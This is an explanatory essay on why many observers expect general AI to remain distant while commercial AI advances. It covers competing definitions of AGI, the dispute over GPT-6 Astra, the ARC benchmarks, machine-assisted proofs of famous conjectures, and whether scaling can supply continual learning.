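# Why some observers expect general AI to remain distant while narrow and commercial AI advances quickly

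## What is general AI, and what exactly do the doubters doubt?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would require intelligence in a person, such as translating a letter, planning a route or spotting a tumour on a scan. Researchers have long classified AI by breadth. A narrow AI does only one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading scans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In 2026, AI products are selling fast and improving every few months, and some of the executives who sell them say AGI has arrived. Many researchers, economists and other executives accept that these products are selling and improving quickly, but still expect AGI to be decades away, out of reach of today's methods, or not dangerous when it comes.

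The term "AGI" is older than the current boom. Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes it as the rallying term of a small group of researchers in the 1990s, a lean period known as an "AI winter". Ben Goertzel, one of the group, recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". These researchers fully expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls an arbitrary point, and used a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for what lay beyond it.

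The best-selling systems of 2026 fit neither label neatly. They are large language models, which are neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting a vast number of numerical weights) trained first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot built on such models, has about a billion users. About 300 million people ask it health questions each week, the company's president says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company says the model can, among other things, lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return from a wage form. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

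One program that writes code, proves theorems and answers a shop's customers is plainly not narrow, but it may not match people's abilities. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told *Fortune* that he asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

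Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Today's models are broad, but their level varies greatly from one task to the next, so sensible people can disagree about what to call the same model.

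### Four definitions

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, a system counts as AGI if it is "highly autonomous" and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Since the definition requires only "most" of this work, a system could qualify even if it were very bad at a large minority of it. "Highly autonomous" is a stricter requirement, since it presumably excludes a tool that needs a person to supervise it. The charter sets no limit on cost and names nobody to judge when a system has met the definition.

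Surveys of AI researchers use two other definitions, both of which appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey conducted in late 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided" machines can do every task better than human workers and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation to the same standard. Respondents had to exclude work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to judge feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could be built would count even if nobody bought it.

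The respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of some seventy years, though one would expect the two to arrive at about the same time because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the estimates differ. They suggest that some respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not about tasks, or may have taken the labour question to be about adoption in spite of its wording. That last misreading is easy to make. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to ignore deployment.

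The most detailed of the four definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. The institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, which in effect makes the panel the judge of whether the definition has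 been met.

A hypothetical system with no body does every desk job better than nearly all professionals, without supervision and at a third of their wage, but it cannot pick up a cup.

| Definition | What the system must beat | Physical work | Cost limit | The system with no body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Part of the total | None | Passes if desk work is more than half of the total |
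| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers, at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | Fails |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers, in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | Fails |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals, on 90% of tasks in every desk occupation | Excluded | Five times the cost of human labour | Passes, once it is on sale |

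Whether a system qualifies under the charter depends on how one measures "most". Desk work might well account for more than half of wages in a rich country, but it might not account for more than half of the hours worked worldwide, because so many people are farmers, builders, drivers and carers. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the phrase "economically valuable" on related grounds. She told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

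Small changes to the imagined system change which definitions it meets. Suppose it costs $100 to have the system do what a professional does for $40. It still passes the institute's test, which would allow up to $200, but it would no longer qualify as HLMI even if it had hands. Or suppose the system is superb at law, accounting and programming but mediocre at social work. It would still meet the charter's definition but not the institute's, which covers every desk occupation. None of the four definitions is therefore the easiest to meet in every case, and a forecast of "AGI by 2040" means little until the forecaster says which one it uses.

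### Four different doubts

Differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but much of it has other causes. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and what risks it poses. Part of the reason is that "general AI is distant" can mean at least four different claims.

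One claim is that machines will not match people across the full range of tasks for decades, whatever method is used. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is well known for this view and for attaching dates to his predictions so that others can check them.

Another doubt concerns method. On this view, today's approach of training ever larger language models on ever more data will not reach AGI, and something else will have to be invented. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is its most persistent advocate. Fortune's author page *Gary Marcus* includes a February 2025 commentary with the words "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" in its headline. Scaling means giving a model more computing power, data and parameters without changing the basic method. This view supports long timelines only if the missing invention will also take a long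 time to find. Someone could agree with Marcus about language models and still expect AGI in five years from a different design.

A third group argues that firms, hospitals and governments will take decades to reorganise around AI, whatever it becomes able to do. People most often associate this view with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat AI as a normal technology, as electricity was. Halperin's forecast sounds similar, but it rests on his doubt that AGI has arrived. He told Roytburg that he expects the next five years to resemble "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard". He also argues that real AGI would raise growth and, with it, interest rates across the economy.

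The remaining claim is that capable machines will not turn on us. Its best-known defender is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. The claim does not logically depend on when AGI arrives, since a person may think AGI harmless because it is remote, or think it both near and harmless. By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in an essay on 6 September 2026 that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

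Each claim also needs its own evidence. Machines proved several old conjectures in 2026, which is evidence about their capability but says almost nothing about how quickly a hospital will change its rotas. Likewise, slow productivity growth is poor evidence that the underlying models are weak.

### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

The release of Astra set off a public dispute over the definition of AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, by Fried's account. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in a passage reproduced by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. OpenAI's launch posts gave scores on benchmarks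 (fixed sets of test tasks) but did not mention AGI, The Next Web noted. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term" while allowing that it was "sort of" here, Information Age reported.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had no such reservations. On 6 September he wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and, as The Next Web pointed out, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. By Roytburg's count, he had declared AGI twice before. When he did so in March, he proposed a modest test, which was whether AI could create a billion-dollar company. An app that went viral and then "kind of dies away" would qualify, according to R&D World, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building another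 Nvidia at zero.

In September, Huang gave no test for general AI. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang's financial interest does not make him wrong. The missing definition is a more serious problem, because without one his claim cannot be checked.

Forrester, a consultancy, also complains that Marcus helped to write a definition of AGI but then argued from a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence. The definition, as Roytburg gives it, concerns matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list, which Marcus drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, includes laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.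 The complaint has some force, since very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay.

Researchers who had worked on general intelligence long before it was fashionable also disagreed with one another. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he could not do himself. He valued its speed but missed a creative spark. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to the way the models learn. He argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet, or use so much computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. A system could not meet this standard through finished work alone, because the standard concerns how much data and energy the work required. People do not meet it either, since Bach wants a machine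 that learns from less than we do.

Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that it was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task because a model has to learn grammar and also a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text, so a machine that masters language gains a much broader capacity. In humans, brain damage can take away speech and leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose, but he says there is no clean line between the linguistic and reasoning parts of a language model. This is a good argument that the models are general, but by his own distinction between breadth and level, it does not show how well they do any given job.

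The most informative verdict may be that of the ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited. The test, ARC-AGI-3, places a model in unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With that software, it also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation called this a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It had said when it launched the test that a full score would not prove AGI, and the test worlds, unlike the real world,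 are closed and follow fixed rules.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputed what Astra did. They disagreed about the standard for general AI, and judged the model by its breadth, creativity, efficiency or ability to make money. By the definitions in the table, a model that cannot do physical work is neither HLMI nor full automation of labour. It might conceivably meet the charter's definition or pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test, but demonstrations and benchmark scores cannot show whether it does, because they don't compare a model with professionals in each occupation. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but such failures would not settle the question either, because a system can fail at trivial things and still outperform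 people at most paid work.

### Does the term name anything?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender would reject the question of what general AI is. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that "AGI" has no precise meaning and refers to no particular forthcoming technology. Definitions vary, they write, mostly to suit the financial interests of whoever offers them. The term consistently suggests awesome power, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. They think this vagueness attracts investment and public money, helps to justify limits on regulation, and lets a governor of California speak as if software will fix homelessness and a former head of Google as if it will fix the climate.

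OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its largest early backer, support them. For years, a contract between the two provided that Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so the companies needed a definition of AGI. Willison (2026) traces the wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents that the press obtained in 2024, AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies handed the decision to an independent panel of experts. In April 2026 they made their payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which apparently ended the clause. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a wording that The Next Web mistook for the one in OpenAI's charter. In Information Age, Johnson asks which humans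 this means and what the systems must be smarter at, and both questions are hard to answer. Even Brockman told Stratechery that AGI was "almost this blurry thing", and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise.

The objection works well against executives' use of "AGI", but less well against the surveys. HLMI and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition are clumsy, but they are specific enough that a system could fail to meet them, which is all a forecast needs. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That was disputable in 2025, and it is a strange description of a model that lays out circuit boards. If "AGI" refers to nothing, as they argue, then the sceptics' claim that "AGI is decades away" is as empty as "AGI has arrived", and anyone defending that claim has to define what they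 think is decades away.

### AI in December 2026

The leading models have kept improving since the dispute over Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, with the best models from Google and Anthropic above 97%, although some smaller models released that autumn scored under 6%. The best systems operate ordinary software through the screen, write programs, draft contracts and tax returns, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They cannot wire a house, and no one has shown that a single model can do nearly all of the work in every desk job as well as a very good professional, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires.

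## Does success at particular tasks show progress towards general intelligence?

People who read a perfect test score or a famous proof as a sign that AGI is close assume that success at one task is a step towards success at all of them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called this the "first-step fallacy". In his view, researchers had believed since their earliest programs that they were "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", and so they counted every improvement, however trivial, as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said they might as well credit the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards a moon landing. The monkey gets nearer to the moon, but reaching it requires something other than climbing.

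Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells both remarks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first fallacy she lists is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her three examples are systems that people had announced as steps towards something larger: Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997; Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program; and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

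Five years on, her examples no longer belong in the same category. Deep Blue played only chess, and today's leading systems use little of its design or Watson's. GPT-3, however, is a direct ancestor of the models that now write software and prove theorems. Calling it a step towards general intelligence may have been a guess, but the guess looks much better than it did in 2021. Dreyfus's objection establishes that success at a task need not be progress towards general intelligence, but it gives no way to tell which successes are.

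### Performance and competence

In a 2017 essay on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks offered an explanation for why people keep mistaking success at a task for general ability. He distinguished performance, which is doing a task, from competence, which is the wider ability we infer from it. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume that the stranger also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether one can eat it. This assumption is nearly always right about people, because someone who can describe the scene has lived in a world with parks and frisbees. An image-captioning program of 2017 could produce the same sentence without having this related knowledge.

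The words we use to describe programs make the error easier to make. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mitchell observed that we naturally say a program that extracts information from texts is "reading" them, and may then assume it does what a human reader does.

Brooks's point implies that an observer has to test separately for broad competence, not that machines lack it. A bad performance can mislead as much as a good one, as OpenAI found last summer with ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game worlds. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but scored poorly on these simple two-dimensional games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the set-up. Under the official set-up, no leading model had got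 past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its long history.

### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to test for breadth in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can build the answers in, or supply so much practice that the system has encountered nearly every situation before the test. One of Chollet's examples was OpenAI Five, a program that beat professional teams at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it within days.

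The formal definition is long, but its core is a ratio:

intelligence ≈ the average, over many tasks, of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of a solution that the system already contains when it starts, and experience is the part it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples leave unexplained. Chollet measures all three with algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something as the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

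Under Chollet's measure of intelligence, if two programs reach the same skill on the same tasks but one drew on ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, that program gets a tenth of the other's score. If the practice examples already cover everything in the test, generalisation difficulty is zero and the program scores zero, however well it performs. Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because that requires finding the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method exists for doing so. Chollet therefore offered a practical substitute, a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

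Some readers accept Chollet's definition as a good account of only one aspect of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency at learning skills. This seems fair, because a person who learns quickly but has no judgement about what is worth learning would do well on Chollet's measure.

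### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each made up of an input and its output, and then one input alone. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing output. In the puzzle below, which is in the style of ARC but not from it, a hash is a blue cell, a dot is a black cell and the letter "o" is a yellow cell.

```
Example 1, input      Example 1, output
.........             .........
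.###.....             .###.....
.#.#.....             .#o#.....
.###.....             .###.....
.........             .........

Example 2, input      Example 2, output
.........             .........
####.###.             ####.###.
#..#.#...             #oo#.#...
####.###.             ####.###.
.........             .........

Test, input
.........
#.#.#####
#.#.#...#
###.#####
.........
```

The first example fits at least three rules. The solver might colour the centre of any three-by-three shape, any black cell with blue on both sides, or any space that blue cells completely enclose. The second example rules out the first two. Its right-hand shape is three cells by three, but the centre stays black, and so do the cells between the two shapes, which have blue on both sides. Only the enclosure rule fits both examples, so in the test the three cells inside the right-hand box turn yellow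 and the cup on the left stays empty.

Most people see this at once, needing to know only that objects have insides and outsides. Chollet restricted ARC to such basic ideas, including counting and simple geometry, so that knowing more facts or words would give nobody an advantage. Each puzzle has its own rule, which limits how much practice on old puzzles can help. A developer could still generate a million puzzles about enclosed spaces and train a model on them until it solved this one from practice, but its score would then be weak evidence of how it handles a new idea.

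### Three versions of the test

AI systems did poorly on the first version of the test for five years. The best entry in a public contest in 2020 solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. GPT-3 scored zero that year, and in 2024 GPT-4o, a far larger and better-trained model, reached about 5%. In a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues at New York University, people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. Chollet concluded that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, but he did not call it AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

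The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several interacting rules in a puzzle, so that brute-force search would work less well. At launch, plain language models scored zero and reasoning models only a few per cent, while the average human tester scored roughly 60%. The winning entry in the 2025 competition, whose entrants must run their systems offline on modest hardware, scored 24.03%. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that the new winner had scored 91.25% and that three other teams had also passed 85%.

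By then the foundation had begun to doubt static puzzles. In 2025 it had noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's code for turning numbers into colours without being told it, which suggests that the puzzles were in its training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced the first major change of format since 2019, a third version that would test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to discover a goal.

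*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced this version, measures Chollet's efficiency by the number of moves a player needs to solve a world on first meeting it. A player who needs few moves wastes little experience. To set the human standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

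Some theorists took such failures as confirmation of their views. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) said that large neural models' persistent difficulty with ARC was "precisely what the present analysis predicts". Six months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the third version of ARC when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

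| Version | What the solver faces | People | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Static grids, one rule to infer | 64% on average | About 20% in the 2020 contest; GPT-3 zero | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Static grids, several rules that interact | About 60% on average | Zero to a few per cent | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
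| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Game worlds without instructions | Can solve every world | Under 1% | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026, with its reasoning preserved) |

ARC Prize, which built the test, had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually succeeded. Astra's result contradicted that forecast. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person, on average. ARC Prize now describes a more binary pattern, in which a leading model that has grasped a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a human. Astra achieved its efficiency partly by writing itself notes in an improvised, algebra-like shorthand that recorded where the objects were and which moves had to come next.

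Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on what one counts. The run without preserved reasoning cost about $26,000, while a human tester earned roughly $13 per game attempted. The count of moves also excludes what the model learned in training. In Chollet's 2019 ratio, any existing knowledge of games would count among Astra's priors and lower its score.

ARC may measure only skill at ARC puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism, and some of the best evidence for it comes from very small systems. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes a model that he trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles, many times GPT-4o's score, but it can do nothing else. On the second version, it solved 7%. Recent contest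 entries are less narrow but depend heavily on their engineers' work. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports scores of 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards for a system built around a freely available language model. Separate agents write small programs that might transform the grids, test them on the examples and pass them to another agent for revision. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices of design and training rather than to any single component.

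Part of those scores came from human ingenuity, as Chollet's theory would predict. That explanation is weaker for Astra, which OpenAI sells as a general model. It uses the same interface for a tax return as for a game, and it had not seen the worlds in the foundation's private set before.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics offers stronger evidence than any puzzle, because nobody designed the problems for machines and specialists had already spent decades on them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth under the equations that describe fluids. OpenAI's proof shows that, in these equations, a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science reported that about 10,000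 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on the same problem, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in a statement quoted in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). He also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Whoever is right, the broad approach came from people. Terence Tao (2026), describing Alpöge and Buckmaster's AI-assisted work on blow-up, traces its strategy to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy is to start with a known flow and keep adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates, just in time for the next. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid blows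 up with no outside force.

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In August, a research version of Anthropic's model Claude had tried and failed to prove it, although Anthropic reported that the attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", three months before Alpöge released the proof.

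The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is the theorem stated. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

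Alpöge's account of working with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis, reproduced at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), only partly supports the sceptical view that the human did the general thinking and the machine did the labour. Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and steered the work towards the right setting, but he says that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and credits the model with a suggestion that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. A specialist quoted by *Quanta Magazine* says the claimed proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects such reactions and also notes *Quanta*'s contrast between these months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from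 a single prompt.

Unlike Deep Blue, Claude and OpenAI's models are general-purpose systems. They also write programs and answer letters, and nobody built them to do number theory. Success at such varied tasks may be a sign of progress towards general intelligence, so Dreyfus's comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon may fit these systems less well.

In mathematics, unlike most work, a computer can check whether an answer is right. During training, a developer can set a model millions of problems, mark its attempts automatically and strengthen whatever led to success. When the model works on a new problem, it can also try repeatedly and keep only what passes. With a checker and 5,000 attempts, a system that finds a valid proof once in every thousand attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time. Without a checker, it produces about five valid proofs and nearly 5,000 invalid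 ones, and nobody knows which are which. A social worker deciding whether a child is safe at home has no such checker and usually gets only one attempt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, sees almost the same limit. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". This large category includes software that must pass its tests, circuits that must work in simulation and, Yudkowsky fears, improving AI itself. It excludes much of teaching, management, diplomacy and care, where people disagree about what a good result is or learn the result only years later.

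Even a checked proof may not give mathematicians the understanding they wanted from it. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) argues that proofs served as a proxy for the real aim, human understanding, and lose value as a proxy once machines can generate them without that understanding. Brooks's distinction applies here too. When a person proves a theorem, colleagues can safely assume that the person can explain it. Alpöge said that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's results by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last.

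### Questions that anyone can answer

Easy problems may show a model's breadth better than hard ones, provided that the test also measures how consistently the model answers them. A model might answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always failed the same 3%, it would still get the other 97% right however often they were asked, and its users could learn what to avoid. If its mistakes were random, it would have only about an 86% chance of answering any given question correctly five times in a row, and an office that repeats the same simple procedure all day would notice the errors.

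On some visual tasks that people find easy, real models have done far worse than this imaginary one. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) set 17 kinds of task that require repeated looking, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 9 of the 85 items, and Claude Fable 5, which was much stronger at reasoning and programming, solved 3. The test is small and the models are no longer the newest, but *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a collection of 2,876 questions about things that people see without effort, also found consistent weaknesses.

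These results fit poorly with the views of Dreyfus and Mitchell, as well as those of the optimists. Both critics expected a lack of common sense to be the obstacle, but counting the regions in a drawing requires very little common sense. The models instead lacked the ability to look at a picture as carefully as a person can. More training may or may not give them this ability, or that of continual learning, which means keeping and building on what one learns at work.

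### How much of the objection survives

Brooks's warning against inferring general competence from performance at one task still applies almost entirely. A model of July 2026 could reason better than most graduates and yet fail to count shapes, a combination no one would predict from experience of people. Anyone who concludes from the Riemann proof that a model could run a hospital competently is making the mistake Brooks described.

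Recent results count against the stronger claim, that success at tasks is not progress towards generality at all. The claim described machines built for one purpose well, but it fits poorly with a line of models that improved at proofs, programming and unfamiliar games within the same year, largely through the same methods. Chollet's tests also count against it. He designed them to isolate abilities that practice cannot provide, and general-purpose models went from under 1% to full marks on the third version in less than nine months. Defenders of the claim can reply that each test was still too narrow. By Chollet's 2024 criterion, that reply is sound for now, because people can still write visual puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for AI. It would be more convincing if defenders named in advance a test that would change their minds.

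Success at a task is therefore most informative about progress towards general intelligence when the developers could not have prepared for the task, nobody steered the system and no checker discarded its mistakes. The famous Riemann proof meets these conditions less well than Astra's play in the unfamiliar games, although those games had fixed rules and a clear end to each level. A comparable result in work without fixed rules or a clear end would be much harder to dismiss.

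## Do today's models lack something that more scale will not supply?

Several prominent researchers accept that larger models do better but expect today's models to fail at work without fixed rules or a clear end. Sarma and colleagues note the observed regularity of scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its performance. But those curves mainly track how well a model predicts text. If some ability does not come with better prediction, a developer could keep scaling indefinitely without getting it. Critics have proposed four such abilities: learning after training ends, learning from few examples, modelling the physical world, and reasoning without making things up.

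### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led computer vision for Tesla's self-driving software, compares an AI agent to an intern and asks why nobody gives it an intern's work. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that agents "just don't work". He said they were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer well, and lacked continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He called these problems tractable but estimated, based on intuition from some 15 years in the field, that fixing them would take about a decade.

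A language model has two kinds of memory, its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training adjusts them, and the developer then freezes them. The context is the text in front of the model during a task, and it disappears when the task ends unless something saves it. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago and the context to working memory. A model asked about a chapter of a book gives a roughly correct account from its weights, and a much better one if the user pastes in the chapter.

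Patel quantified the difference using Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The version with 70 billion parameters stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. At that rate, a context of a million tokens, the length of several novels, would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Newer designs compress this store, but years of a busy office's correspondence would still not fit.

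The obvious remedy is to keep training the weights while the model works. But new training tends to overwrite old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. There are also commercial difficulties. A company that serves millions of customers from one set of weights would have to maintain a separate version for each customer or risk passing one firm's secrets to another. It would also have to keep testing the model as it changed.

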